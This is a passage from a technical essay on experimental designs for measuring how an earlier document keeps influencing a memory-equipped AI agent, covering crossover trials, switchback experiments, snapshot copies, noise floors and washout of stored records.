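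If carryover were 16 points whichever document was current, averaging the two comparisons would make it easier to detect. The average has variance $(s_b^2+s_w^2)/n$, with $n$ agents per sequence. With the 100 assistants of the earlier example, now 25 to a sequence, the standard error would be 7.1 points instead of 12.2, and the trial would detect the carryover about 62% of the time instead of 26%. However, the trial would estimate the direct effect less precisely, because half the agents never change documents.

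Microsoft uses the same four groups to test changes to websites. Guo and Deng (2015), in *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment*, call this the "re-randomized" design because it amounts to randomising users again between two periods. Their analysis needs changing for agents. It includes carryover only for users who go from the new version back to the old one, so it assumes that AA and BA do not differ. They also advise dropping the carryover term and refitting the model when the term is not significant. This is the kind of preliminary test that discredited Grizzle's procedure, and it makes little sense when the aim is to measure carryover.

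### What a third session adds

An evaluator can also keep two sequences and make them longer. In the ABB/BAA design, every agent changes documents once and then reads the same document again. Subtracting the BAA group's average from the ABB group's average in each session gives, under the same model,

$$d_1=\tau,\qquad d_2=-\tau+\lambda,\qquad d_3=-\tau-\lambda,$$

so half of $d_2-d_3$ estimates the carryover gap. This estimate compares each agent's second session with its own third session, so its variance is $s_w^2/n$, the same as that of the treatment estimate in an AB/BA trial. With 50 assistants per sequence, the standard error falls to 3.5 points.

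That precision depends on carryover lasting one session only. In session 3 the model allows for the document from session 2 and ignores the one from session 1. It also assumes that document A carries over onto itself as strongly as onto document B. The same invented rates show what happens when these assumptions fail:

| What document A's note does | ABB rates | BAA rates | Carryover estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
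| Acts for one session | 60, 36, 20 | 20, 60, 76 | 16 |
| Never fades | 60, 36, 36 | 20, 60, 76 | 8 |
| Acts for one session, adds nothing while A is current | 60, 36, 20 | 20, 60, 60 | 8 |
| Never fades, adds nothing while A is current | 60, 36, 36 | 20, 60, 60 | 0 |

The last row plausibly describes an agent with a memory file. The note raises the recommendation rate from 20% to 36% whenever the article is absent, but the trial would produce an estimate of zero with a small standard error.

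With more sequences, we don't need to assume that the effect ends after one session. One of Koner's examples uses the four sequences ABA, BAB, AAB and BBA, whose first two sessions are Balaam's design. In session 3, the ABA and BBA assistants both read document A, having read document B in session 2. They differ only in what they read in session 1, so comparing them measures carryover at a lag of two sessions. Comparing AAB with BAB does the same with document B as the current input. For much longer lags, it is simpler to give one group document A and another document B, follow both with identical neutral sessions, and compare the groups at the end.

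### Williams squares for several inputs

With four documents there are 24 possible orders. A Williams square uses only four of them:

| Sequence | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each document appears once in every sequence and once in every session, which Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* calls uniformity. If rates are higher in later sessions for some unrelated reason, this raises the rates for all four documents equally. Each document also comes directly after every other document exactly once, so any one-session carryover from document A falls equally on B, C and D. For example, A follows B in sequence 3, C in sequence 2 and D in sequence 4. According to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues,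 2025), William Cochran first discussed the risk of carryover in such experiments in 1939, and Williams showed around 1950 that balanced orders give more precise estimates than unbalanced ones.

The construction does not work for every number of inputs. With three documents, the sequences ABC, BCA and CAB put B directly after A twice but never put A directly after B, so an evaluator needs all six possible orders.

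Carryover can bias a simple comparison of averages even in a balanced design. Suppose only document A has any carryover, worth 16 points in the next session. B, C and D each follow A in one of their four appearances, which raises their averages by 4 points. A never follows itself, so its average gets no such increase and the comparison understates A by 4 points relative to the others. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) describes the belief that random order cancels carryover as "often overly optimistic". An evaluator has to include carryover in the statistical model and estimate it, which a balanced design makes efficient. Estimating a document's carryover onto itself also requires some sequences that repeat a document back to back, as in the set ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA.

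The square is also of little use for measuring effects that last longer. Document A never comes exactly two sessions before document C. It comes two sessions before D only in sequence 1, with B in between, and B directly precedes D nowhere else. If the assistant behaves oddly with D in that session, the square cannot separate B's influence from A's. And if A's note never fades, B, C and D each come after A in two of their four appearances, so the simple comparison understates A by 8 points instead of 4. Penn State calls the designs that would separate longer carryover from treatment effects "very cumbersome and not practical", which is why investigators usually assume such carryover is negligible. Whether they can assume this may depend on the length of the washout, and there are no grounds for assuming it when nobody has cleared the agent's memory.

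### Randomising order in practice

An evaluator should shuffle both the inputs under test and the ordinary tasks around them, separately for each run. If every run uses the same shuffled task order, that order is still fixed. Sessions within a run share a memory, so they are not independent. Ten runs of 30 sessions therefore count as ten units, whatever order the sessions come in.

For two inputs over many sessions, Missault and colleagues offer a convenient method. Half the runs get random schedules with equal numbers of As and Bs, and each of the other runs gets the exact opposite of one of those schedules. Every run then reads each document equally often, and in every session half the runs read A. They tested this kind of balance by adding artificial effects to 14 days of sales data for 10,000 products. When the effect acted only through carryover to the next day, an analysis that allowed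 for one day of carryover failed to detect it in 25% of simulated trials with balanced schedules, against 72% when independent coin flips set each product's schedule. An analysis that ignored carryover missed almost the whole effect.

When many agents run side by side, the evaluator can instead assign documents session by session. Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues (2026), in *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments*, group units by their treatment in the previous period, then randomly assign half of each group to each treatment. This recreates the four groups of Balaam's design in every session, each with a quarter of the agents. They also redraw the assignment until the groups match on earlier outcomes. They want to compare units that stayed on one treatment with units that stayed on the other, but an evaluator can also use the groups that changed treatment to estimate carryover.

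Tasks often depend on earlier ones, as when one session creates a spreadsheet of suppliers and another updates it. The simplest restriction is to treat such tasks as a chain and shuffle whole chains, keeping the order inside each. To let chains interleave, the evaluator can draw complete random orders and discard any that put a task before something it needs. A later randomisation test must draw its orders by the same rule. When only one order is feasible, the evaluator can still randomise whether a run reads document A or document B at a given point. The difference between the runs is still a fair estimate of carryover for that order of tasks.

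A fixed order is a bigger problem for measuring how carryover changes with lag. Suppose a benchmark always presents the document in session 1, then asks about chairs in session 3, catering in session 6 and an office move in session 9. The exposed and control runs differ by 16 points on chairs, 5 on catering and 0 on the move. The effect may be fading, or the tasks may differ in how sensitive they are to the document. The catering question might show 5 points at any lag, and the office move may be so hard that the assistant never gets as far as naming a supplier. Comparing exposed runs with control runs removes a task's general difficulty but not its sensitivity to the document. Since each task appears at only one lag, the effect of lag can't be separated from that sensitivity. Rotating the three questions through the three positions in different runs makes it possible to separate them. Moving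 the document instead works less well, because a document that arrives in session 7 enters a fuller memory than one that arrives in session 1.

Some runs will also break off early, and the evaluator shouldn't just discard them, because crashing more often after one document than after the other is itself an effect of the document. Guo and Deng give the example of a new feature so faulty that users never return for the second period. They record whether each user appeared at all, alongside the outcome.

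### Switchback experiments on a single agent

Some agents exist only once, such as a workplace assistant whose memory the whole company shares, and can't be split into one half that sees document A and another that doesn't. Ride-hailing companies have the same difficulty with a city, because a new fare for some drivers affects the rest. They run switchback experiments, which switch one unit at random between two conditions over time.

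Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) give the standard treatment in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*. They assume a carryover horizon of $m$ periods, meaning that an outcome depends only on the conditions in the current period and the $m$ before it. They estimate the difference between always having one condition and always having the other. To do this, they use periods in which the last $m+1$ conditions were all the same, and give more weight to outcomes whose history was less likely.

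This makes block length a compromise. If the experimenter flips a coin before every period and $m=2$, only a quarter of periods have the same condition as both periods before them. Longer blocks provide more usable periods but fewer of the coin flips that make the comparison fair. Bojinov and colleagues derived the schedule with the smallest worst-case variance. The experimenter flips a fair coin every $m$ periods, except that the first and last blocks are twice as long. For 12 periods and $m=2$, the flips come before periods 1, 5, 7 and 9. In a simulation with 120 periods, this schedule had a variance of 26.8, compared with 33.7 for a flip in every period and 27.9 for blocks of three.

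A wrong horizon matters more than a slightly wrong block length. In another of their simulations, the true effect was 3, with 1 coming from the current period and 1 from each of the two before it. Assuming a horizon of three earlier periods left the estimate correct on average but raised its variance from 8.0 to 11.9. Assuming a horizon of one earlier period gave an average estimate of 2, because the analysis ignored the oldest contribution.

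The analyst can use a randomisation test to check whether the conditions had any effect. If they had none, the recorded outcomes would have been the same under every possible schedule. The analyst therefore draws thousands of new schedules by the original coin-flipping rule and recalculates the estimate for each using the unchanged outcomes. The p-value is the share of these estimates that are larger than the original one. The test requires no assumptions about how outcomes vary or whether neighbouring sessions resemble each other, and it remains valid even if the assumed horizon is wrong. However, a significant result could come from the direct effect, carryover or both.

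In *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, Liu and Zhong (2026) test the narrower claim that using A throughout and using B throughout would give the same outcomes. Reshuffling the whole schedule no longer works, because the claim doesn't cover outcomes under a mixture of A and B. Before the experiment, they group neighbouring blocks into sections. Afterwards, they keep only the sections that happened to have one condition throughout, drop the first $m$ periods of each, and reassign each remaining section as a whole.

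This can use up data quickly. With fair coins, a test at the 5% level needs at least five usable sections, because the smallest possible p-value with four is 1/16. Their ride-hailing simulation has 300 blocks of 1,000 requests. With an assumed horizon of 5,000 requests, each section needs six blocks, so there are only 50 sections, and each has a 1 in 32 chance of having the same fare throughout. The chance of getting fewer than five usable sections is 98%.

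Their test for carryover itself is more directly useful for agents. Suppose an assistant works in blocks of five sessions, a coin decides which document it reads throughout each block, and the evaluator wants to know whether carryover outlasts two sessions. The procedure, in its simplest form, is:

1. Pair the blocks, 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on.
2. In each even-numbered block, drop the first two sessions and average the outcomes of the other three.
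3. Compare the averages that followed an A block with those that followed a B block.
4. Redraw only the coins for the odd-numbered blocks, keep everything else fixed, and see how often chance produces a difference as large.

If carryover lasts at most two sessions, the document in the odd block can no longer matter by then, so a significant difference is evidence that carryover lasts longer. The evaluator can repeat the test for longer horizons and stop at the first one the test does not reject. The longest rejected horizon is a lower bound on how long carryover lasts, with 95% confidence. The horizon where testing stops does not estimate how long carryover lasts, because the test may have lacked the power to reject it. In Liu and Zhong's simulations, power was highest when the effect continued just past the tested horizon and lower when it appeared only at more distant lags.

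When two comparable units are available, Bojinov and colleagues suggest running one under a short assumed carryover horizon and the other under a longer one. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the shorter horizon was too short. Both methods also require that future conditions do not affect present behaviour. An agent will normally satisfy this unless it can read the schedule of conditions.

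### When a stored record never fades

Bojinov and colleagues note that the effect of surge pricing in a city typically dissipates after an hour or two, presumably because drivers finish their trips and move on. No comparable physical process empties an agent's memory file. An agent has a finite horizon if its software deletes every record, and everything derived from it, after a fixed number of sessions, but few of the systems described earlier come close to that. A note in a searched store can also lie unused for ten sessions until a question matches it, so an evaluator who stops testing at the first horizon that passes the test may stop too soon.

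The carryover test can also miss a permanent effect. Suppose that reading document A once writes a permanent note, and that reading it again changes nothing. Redrawing the coin for an odd-numbered block then matters only if every earlier block was a B block, because otherwise the note already exists. This condition always holds for blocks 1 and 2, but its probability is one in four for blocks 3 and 4 and one in 16 for blocks 5 and 6. These probabilities add up to an average of no more than about 1.3 informative pairs of blocks per agent, however long the experiment runs, so the test would very probably miss the change.

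Many fresh agents are strongly preferable to one long-running agent when the evaluator can choose. Suppose 40 assistants start without any notes, and in session 1, 20 read document A and 20 read document B. Each assistant then contributes a first exposure. The randomisation test is also simpler. All 40 go through the same later sessions, and the evaluator reshuffles the labels "A" and "B" among them to see how often chance alone separates the groups as widely. The calculation needs no horizon, so the comparison is as valid at a lag of 50 sessions as at a lag of one. The weakness of this design is that fresh agents have nearly empty memories. A new note about a furniture supplier has little competition there, but in an assistant that has worked for a year, a search might never return it.

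## Comparing copies of the same agent

An evaluator can save a snapshot, a complete copy of an agent's state, and start it twice, giving one copy document A and the other document B. Both copies begin with the same notes and files, including the same stored complaint about late deliveries. This is close to observing one patient both with and without a drug during the same week, which is impossible. An evaluator can also copy an assistant that has worked for a year to test whether a new note has any effect in a memory that already holds many others, which a trial of new agents can't show.

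Two copies share a lasting tendency to recommend the supplier ($S$ in the earlier model), so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one copy's result from the other's. The difference between two copies has variance $2s_w^2$, compared with $2(s_b^2+s_w^2)$ for the difference between two unrelated agents. With the invented figures from the AB/BA trial ($s_b$ and $s_w$ both 25 points), starting each of 50 snapshots twice would give a standard error of 5.0 points. This design would detect 16 points of carryover about 89% of the time, compared with 62% for Balaam's design with the same number of runs.

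These figures assume that document A has the same effect on every assistant. If the effect varies between firms, the estimate is less precise, and improving it requires snapshots of more assistants, because even a hundred copies of one assistant give a precise estimate only for that assistant.

### From snapshot to probe

The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Stop the agent between sessions and save its memory store, search index, workspace files, scheduled tasks and settings, together with the exact model version and the contents of any simulated mailbox or database.
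2. Start several copies and randomly choose half of them to read document A (the exposed runs). The others read document B (the control runs).
3. Put every copy through the same later sessions, with the same requests in the same order.
4. At the chosen lag, put the same probe to every copy and repeat it several times.
5. Reduce each run to one number, such as the share of answers that recommend the supplier, and compare the two groups of runs.

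Random assignment still matters when the copies are identical, because the server or the model may change while the experiment runs. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) makes the general point that starting branches from a frozen state doesn't establish causation unless the study also has suitable controls and repeats.

Copying an agent requires saving more than its conversation, because its tools may already have changed things that the conversation doesn't capture. The system in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the whole execution state just before the user's next message, so each branch starts with those changes in place.

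Copies restored from an incomplete snapshot can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, showed this in a simulated environment where tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time, and a fixed script replaced the language model. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each, using the same random seed (the number that starts a random sequence) as the original run. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at the 5% failure rate and 20 of the 24 at the 20% rate. The snapshot did not record the original run's position in its random sequence, so all five copies resumed from the same wrong point. Saving the correct position removed every discrepancy.

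If exposed and control runs start from the same restored state, this error does not favour either of them. The perfect agreement among the copies is a more serious problem, because an evaluator who used them to measure chance variation would find none and would then treat any difference between exposed and control runs as real. Repeats therefore need different seeds, and the evaluator should compare a restored copy with the original's continuation. Comparing only final scores would not have revealed the problem, because those never differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such discrepancies change the behaviour of an agent run by a language model. In a second environment, they found that restoring saved files had no effect until they reset the database connections still open in memory, and that no error message appeared.

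Sometimes the evaluator only has a snapshot from after the exposure, for example when investigating an incident. The evaluator can still edit the agent's stored history and continue from there, but this measures a narrower effect because it doesn't undo changes the input has already caused in the world. If the assistant had asked the supplier for a quotation, the reply would still be in the edited copy's mailbox, even though that copy had no memory of document A. Starting from a snapshot taken before the exposure avoids this mismatch.

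### What each comparison arm rules out

Two arms are enough to measure carryover, but more are needed to explain it. These invented rates show the chair question put to copies of one assistant:

| What the copy went through | Recommends the supplier |
|---|---|
| Read document A | 60% |
| Read document B | 35% |
| Did the session with no document | 32% |
| Read document A, lost its memory store before the probe | 42% |
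| Read document B, lost its memory store before the probe | 30% |

The first two rows give a carryover of 25 percentage points. As before, the control copies read a neutral text, which should match document A in length and format. *RoutePrism* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of control for single records. Putting a lost record back restored the agent's accuracy, while adding an irrelevant record of equal length did not.

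The copy with no document shows whether the neutral text itself had an effect. Here its rate differs from that of the neutral copy by only 3 points. If the rate without a document had been 10%, the supplier's name alone would have accounted for half of the rise from 10% to 60%.

Deleting the memory store shows which channel carried the influence. When the store is deleted from both groups, the exposed copies still recommend the supplier 12 percentage points more often than the control copies, so part of the effect must have survived elsewhere, perhaps in a draft shortlist in the workspace. The last row is necessary because deleting the store also removes unrelated memories, which can itself change how often the assistant recommends the supplier. Comparing the exposed copies' 42% with the 35% for control copies that kept their store would wrongly suggest that only 7 points had survived.

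An evaluator can reset another channel, the files an agent works on, in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. The success rate per bug was 58.9% when each attempt started from a corrected set of files, and 36.5% when the agent inherited the files as earlier attempts had left them.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company, as it approached collapse. Safety violations accumulated over time both for the assistant with memory and for one without, because the messages themselves became more sensitive. Without the no-memory arm, this accumulation could have looked like evidence that the assistant's growing memory was making it less safe. A no-memory arm can show whether memory as a whole matters, but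 not which input is responsible.

*From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions that an evaluator must meet to attribute a difference between copies to the memory store. Each copy must hold the state that its input would produce, the copies must not affect one another, and the input must have no route to the probe except through memory. Zou and colleagues meet the last condition by removing the input from every other channel before the probe.

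### Probing a discarded copy

Asking the chair question can change the agent, because most systems write a record after each session. A probe at lag 1 may leave a note that the agent recommended the praised supplier for chairs, and at lag 5 the agent may find that note and repeat the recommendation. Exposed runs would produce more of these notes than control runs, which would make the effect of document A seem to last longer than it does.

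Language models respond to their own earlier answers. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel. When a model rated each sum in a separate prompt, it often gave even small sums nearly the maximum rating. Two of the models also rated the sums one after another with their previous ratings in view. Their ratings followed the size of the sum more closely in this condition, and the fitted exponent, which is 1 for a straight line, rose from about 0.16–0.20 to 0.34–0.56. The earlier ratings were in the prompt rather than in a memory store, but a note retrieved from memory would also be added to the prompt.

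To keep the probe from affecting the run, an evaluator can save the run's state at each lag, put the probe to a temporary copy and then delete that copy. Al-Tawaha and colleagues get similar protection by probing memory snapshots in read-only mode. Discarding the whole copy is safer if the agent can also write files or send messages during the probe. Some users do ask about chairs every week, and an evaluator who wants to include the effect of this repetition can add those questions to the intervening sessions of both arms.

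### The noise floor

Copies give different answers even when their histories are the same. The noise floor is the amount by which repeated answers differ for that reason alone, and the evaluator has to subtract it before attributing any disagreement to document A. Xu and colleagues, in RoutePrism, use a corrected measure that can be written as

$$D = H_{\text{between}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(H_{\text{exposed}} + H_{\text{control}}\right).$$

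$H_{\text{between}}$ is the probability that an exposed answer and a control answer disagree. $H_{\text{exposed}}$ and $H_{\text{control}}$ are the probabilities that two answers from the same arm disagree, so each arm needs at least two answers.

If the recommendation rate is 60% for exposed copies and 35% for control copies, an exposed answer and a control answer disagree 53% of the time ($0.60\times0.65+0.40\times0.35$). Two exposed answers disagree 48% of the time and two control answers 45.5%, for an average of 46.75%. Subtracting this average from 53% leaves a corrected disagreement of only 6.25 percentage points.

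For a yes/no answer, corrected disagreement equals the square of the difference in rates, here $0.25^2$. For answers with more options it is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a(p_a-q_a)^2$, where $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the probabilities of answer $a$ in the exposed and control arms. Squaring makes moderate effects look tiny and hides their direction, so the plain difference in rates is a better summary for the supplier question. Corrected disagreement is more useful when the assistant could name any of a dozen suppliers and nobody knows in advance which ones an input will make more likely. On one set of 146 questions in RoutePrism, answers from two versions of a memory disagreed 65.9% of the time and repeated answers from the same version disagreed 12.3% of the time, giving a corrected disagreement of 0.536.

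Repeating answers only in the control arm saves money but can miss an effect of document A. If the control copies recommend the supplier half the time, an exposed answer disagrees with a control answer half the time, whatever the exposed rate is. Two control answers also disagree half the time, so the difference between the two disagreement rates is zero even if document A makes the assistant recommend the supplier every time.

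Noise can also inflate simpler counts. Al-Tawaha and colleagues count a violation as memory-induced when the agent with memory gives an unsafe answer and the agent without memory gives a safe one. If each agent had a 20% chance of giving an unsafe answer, 16% of pairs would meet both conditions by chance. They also require the unsafe content to be traceable to a retrieved memory, which presumably removes most of these cases. However, they do not subtract pairs in which only the agent without memory gives an unsafe answer.

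Repeating the probe on one final state captures only part of the noise, because the sessions between exposure and probe also vary randomly. One control run might save a note about preferring local firms in session 4, and all of its later answers would reflect that. With one exposed run and one control run, repeated answers could establish that the two final states differ without showing that document A caused the difference. Within-arm disagreement should therefore be measured between answers from different runs in the same arm. RoutePrism's main tests did not need multiple runs per arm because they build memory with deterministic rules, whereas an agent that writes its own summaries can produce different memories from the same inputs.

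### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Even at zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, identical requests often produce different answers.

Copies of the same agent can respond differently to the same input partly because computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who identify varying server load as the main reason that nearly all hosted models are non-deterministic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be fully repeatable for a given batch and still give a different result when the same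 request is processed in a different batch. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation, because it doesn't come from random sampling.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) removed the batch problem by sending requests one at a time, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The remaining variation came from the server's cache, which stores calculations for text that successive requests have in common. With this reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations. The reused numbers differed slightly from freshly calculated ones, which sometimes changed a token. In an agent, that token may be part of a tool call, which affects everything that follows. For one model, 37.4% of 80 multi-step tasks took a different course depending on whether the server reused or recalculated the numbers. This rose to 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to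 four bits. In a separate test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

The cache also keeps traces of earlier requests, so one run can affect another. If an evaluator ran all the exposed copies before the control copies on the same server, the two groups would run with different cache states. Mixing the order of the runs, or restarting the server before each, prevents this. A command to clear the cache may not be enough. The one tested in *Same Request, Different Answer* returned a success message but left the cached data in place.

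Small numerical differences matter most when a decision is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them across several models and processors and found that they hardly affected token probabilities near 0 or 1, but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. When an assistant is undecided between two suppliers, its probabilities are in that middle range, where a stored note is also most likely to change its choice.

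Exact repetition is possible, but it makes models run more slowly. LMSYS, the group that develops the model-serving program SGLang, reports in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that SGLang's deterministic mode is about 34% slower on average. The mode also lets users repeat random sampling exactly by setting a seed for each request. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required determinism slowed its whole batch, cutting throughput by 56%. Evaluators who run their own models can accept the slowdown to get exact repetition, but those who rent models usually don't have that option. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests with the same seed, a hosted model reproduced none of four answers, while a model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34.

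A single pair of answers would not be enough even if the agent were perfectly repeatable. The noise floor would then be zero, so any difference between the exposed and control copies would count as an effect, even one caused by an irrelevant change of wording in a note. Using several neutral documents instead of one helps guard against this. If two neutral documents lead to different answers as often as document A and a neutral document do, the praise in document A is probably not responsible.

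### SocCogEval

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) uses copies to test whether a long conversation changes an agent's answers to unrelated questions. Each run of its protocol, SocCogEval, has eight agents with the same model, instructions and settings. The agents have to divide a budget, either a community fund (the Greenfield scenario) or a company's spending on automation and training (Riverton).

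The experiment varies two factors, a private brief and interaction between agents. Half the agents get a document favouring one set of priorities, and the other half get a document favouring another. Over 30 rounds, the agents talk in random pairs, only within their own half of the group, and a memory system stores material from the conversations. A solo generation condition keeps the briefs, the memory and the number of calls to the model, but each agent reasons without hearing from the others.

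Before and after, every agent fills in the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire designed for people. It gives scores on a five-point scale for five traits, such as extraversion. Zheng and colleagues define drift as the sum of the absolute changes in the five scores and average it over the eight agents in a run. The results for their main model, Qwen3-122B, were:

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Drift, Greenfield | Drift, Riverton |
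|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and interaction | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Brief and solo generation | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Brief only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Interaction only | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| Neither | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

The main comparison is between the first and third rows, which have the same briefs and differ only in interaction. The effect is +0.917 in Greenfield and +0.912 in Riverton, or about 0.18 points per trait. There are 1,287 ways to divide the 13 runs into groups of eight and five. In Greenfield, the actual division gives the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or about 0.0008. In Riverton, the p-value is 0.0039.

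These tests correctly count each run once, so 64 agents in eight runs provide eight observations, because agents that talk to one another share a history. But the evidence that interaction made agents in the same run more alike is weak. In both scenarios, the estimated correlation within runs was slightly higher for agents that had only received a brief. The experiment provides stronger evidence that interaction changed the agents' answers than that it caused the loss of independence described in the title.

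The solo condition also casts doubt on calling the effect "social". Writing alone for 30 rounds raised drift by 0.688 and 0.713 compared with the brief alone, about three quarters of the full effect. The remaining 0.230 and 0.200 could easily be chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). With so few runs, interaction may still add something, but most of the change came from prolonged activity and stored text, with or without other agents. Without the solo condition, readers would have attributed the whole effect to conversation. The solo and interaction runs are only approximately matched, because the earlier interaction runs did not log how many tokens they used.

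The questionnaire is a weak instrument for this purpose. It was validated on people, models may know its items from their training data, and nobody has shown that a shift of 0.18 points changes what an agent does. Zheng and colleagues made it their primary outcome without preregistering that choice. Two other probes, for conformity and for consistency of wording, showed an effect of interaction in Riverton but not in Greenfield. Drift adds up absolute changes, so it also rises if answers become more erratic. This doesn't explain the Greenfield result, because extraversion and neuroticism scores there rose in all eight runs relative to the brief-only average, and drift varied less between runs than it did with the brief alone. In Riverton, drift varied about four times as much as with the brief alone, though agreeableness fell in all eight runs.

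Repeating the questionnaire at temperature zero gave effects of +1.227 and +1.094, which rules out random sampling as the cause. This result is less informative about what the agents had absorbed, because the brief-only copies received the same prompt before and after. Their drift was therefore automatically zero, and any extra text that changed an answer would have counted as an effect.

Results for other models varied widely. With eight interaction runs and five brief-only runs per scenario, GPT-4.1-mini showed effects of +0.112 and +0.003, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed +1.645 and +1.289. The results for GLM-4.7-Flash were uninformative because two answers to the same prompt differed by 4.85 points, close to the 5.67 expected from random answering.

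SocCogEval always gave the questionnaire immediately after the last round, so it does not show whether the effect would last through even one ordinary session.

### Where copying fails

Users generally cannot take a snapshot of a hosted assistant. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* describes how to upload old conversations to a new account, but memories and settings do not move with them. The new assistant reads the conversations as a file in its context window, so a test on it would measure a direct effect instead of carryover. OpenAI's improved memory can also use past chats to update itself, so the stored state may change between exposure and probe without any action by the user. An evaluator can open many accounts and give them all the same sessions, but their memories will already differ by chance before the exposure. These accounts are separate agents,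 so some of the precision gained from copying is lost.

The provider also controls the model. In one of SocCogEval's smaller comparisons, the recorded model name was "deepseek-chat" for the interaction runs and "deepseek-v4-flash" for the brief-only runs. Zheng and colleagues could not recover the exact versions, so the comparison may partly measure a change of model. Running both sets at the same time reduces this risk.

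Outside services complicate the comparison even when the evaluator owns everything else. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in their paper on *Planarian*, a system for saving and restoring agents' working environments, point out that existing snapshots of an agent's container include its files and running programs but not a remote database or calendar. If both copies of the office assistant use the same mailbox and the exposed copy asks the supplier for a quotation, the control copy can read the reply, which shrinks the difference between them.

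Planarian records how to reverse each supported change to a remote service, for example by keeping the old values of a database row. This would let an evaluator run one branch, undo its effects and then run the other. It works only for operations that can be reversed, which excludes sending an email to a supplier. After a rollback, Planarian also tells the agent what happened in earlier attempts so that the agent can avoid repeating mistakes. This would spoil a carryover test, because the control copy would learn what the exposed copy had done. Giving each copy its own instance of a simulated service avoids both problems. For systems that act in the physical world, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* notes that branching normally requires a digital representation of the observed state first, so the results depend on its accuracy.

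When agents work together, the evaluator has to save the whole group and treat each restored group as one run. If the purchasing assistant exchanges messages with a budgeting assistant, a copy of the first alone will either lose its partner or share it with another copy. People can also carry information between versions, but the evaluator cannot copy them. For example, colleagues who see one version of a shared workplace assistant recommend a supplier may repeat the suggestion to the other version. To test such an assistant in live use, the evaluator has to rely on the switchback experiment and its assumptions about how long carryover lasts.

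## Washout: removing an earlier input and checking that it is gone

In a switchback experiment on a shared assistant, the influence of one document must end before the next document arrives. In drug trials, investigators usually achieve this by waiting. The body removes many drugs at a rate proportional to the amount present, so about 3% remains after five half-lives. Shi and Ye distinguish passive washout, in which participants take nothing during the gap, from active washout, in which they take a treatment during the gap but investigators delay measurement until its effect is steady. In both cases, investigators don't have to locate the first drug because the body clears it.

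Time alone does not erase a stored record. Some memory systems imitate forgetting by giving rarely used records less weight in searches, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, points out that these records remain stored and the right query can still retrieve them. Another survey, *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), distinguishes forgetting, which makes a memory less likely to come up, from deletion, which changes what the system stores. It describes Kumiho, a system that keeps outdated memories but leaves them out of searches unless someone explicitly asks for them. An agent with such a memory could pass a test made up of ordinary questions while still storing the earlier input.

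### Four kinds of washout

An evaluator who wants to remove document A's influence has four main options:

| Washout | What it can remove | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Run unrelated sessions | The note's place in search results; details that later summaries drop | The note itself, and any file the software always loads |
| Delete the record | That copy | Summaries, notes and replies derived from it |
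| Reset one channel, such as the memory store | Everything in that channel | Working files, scheduled tasks, changed weights |
| Restore a full snapshot from before the exposure | Everything inside the agent | Sent messages, changes to outside services, what people remember |

Unrelated sessions work mainly by adding records that compete with the earlier one when the agent searches its memory. If a search returns the five closest records, the note from document A drops out once five others match the request better. Five sessions about office furniture could displace it for the chair question, but a hundred about travel bookings may not change its rank. Unrelated sessions are therefore a weak washout for requests closely related to the note, where the note matters most.

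Deleting the record of an earlier input leaves behind whatever the agent wrote after reading it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they live in Paris. If the two messages that say so are deleted, anyone can still work out the city from the later replies. An input can also keep influencing replies after it has left the context window. In a second example, the assistant reads only the last five messages, but the city still influences its reply in message 8, because it had read message 1 when it wrote message 4, and message 4 when it wrote message 8.

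Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, records which messages the model had in its context when it wrote each reply. Deleting a message also deletes every reply written with it in context, every reply written with those replies in context, and so on. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) applies the same rule to summaries and extracted facts, and proves that whatever remains is independent of the deleted input. The proof assumes that the agent's inputs are independent of one another, which may not hold for an agent that acts. If document A leads the agent to request a quotation, the supplier's reply arrives as a new input, and the rule would keep it when document A is deleted.

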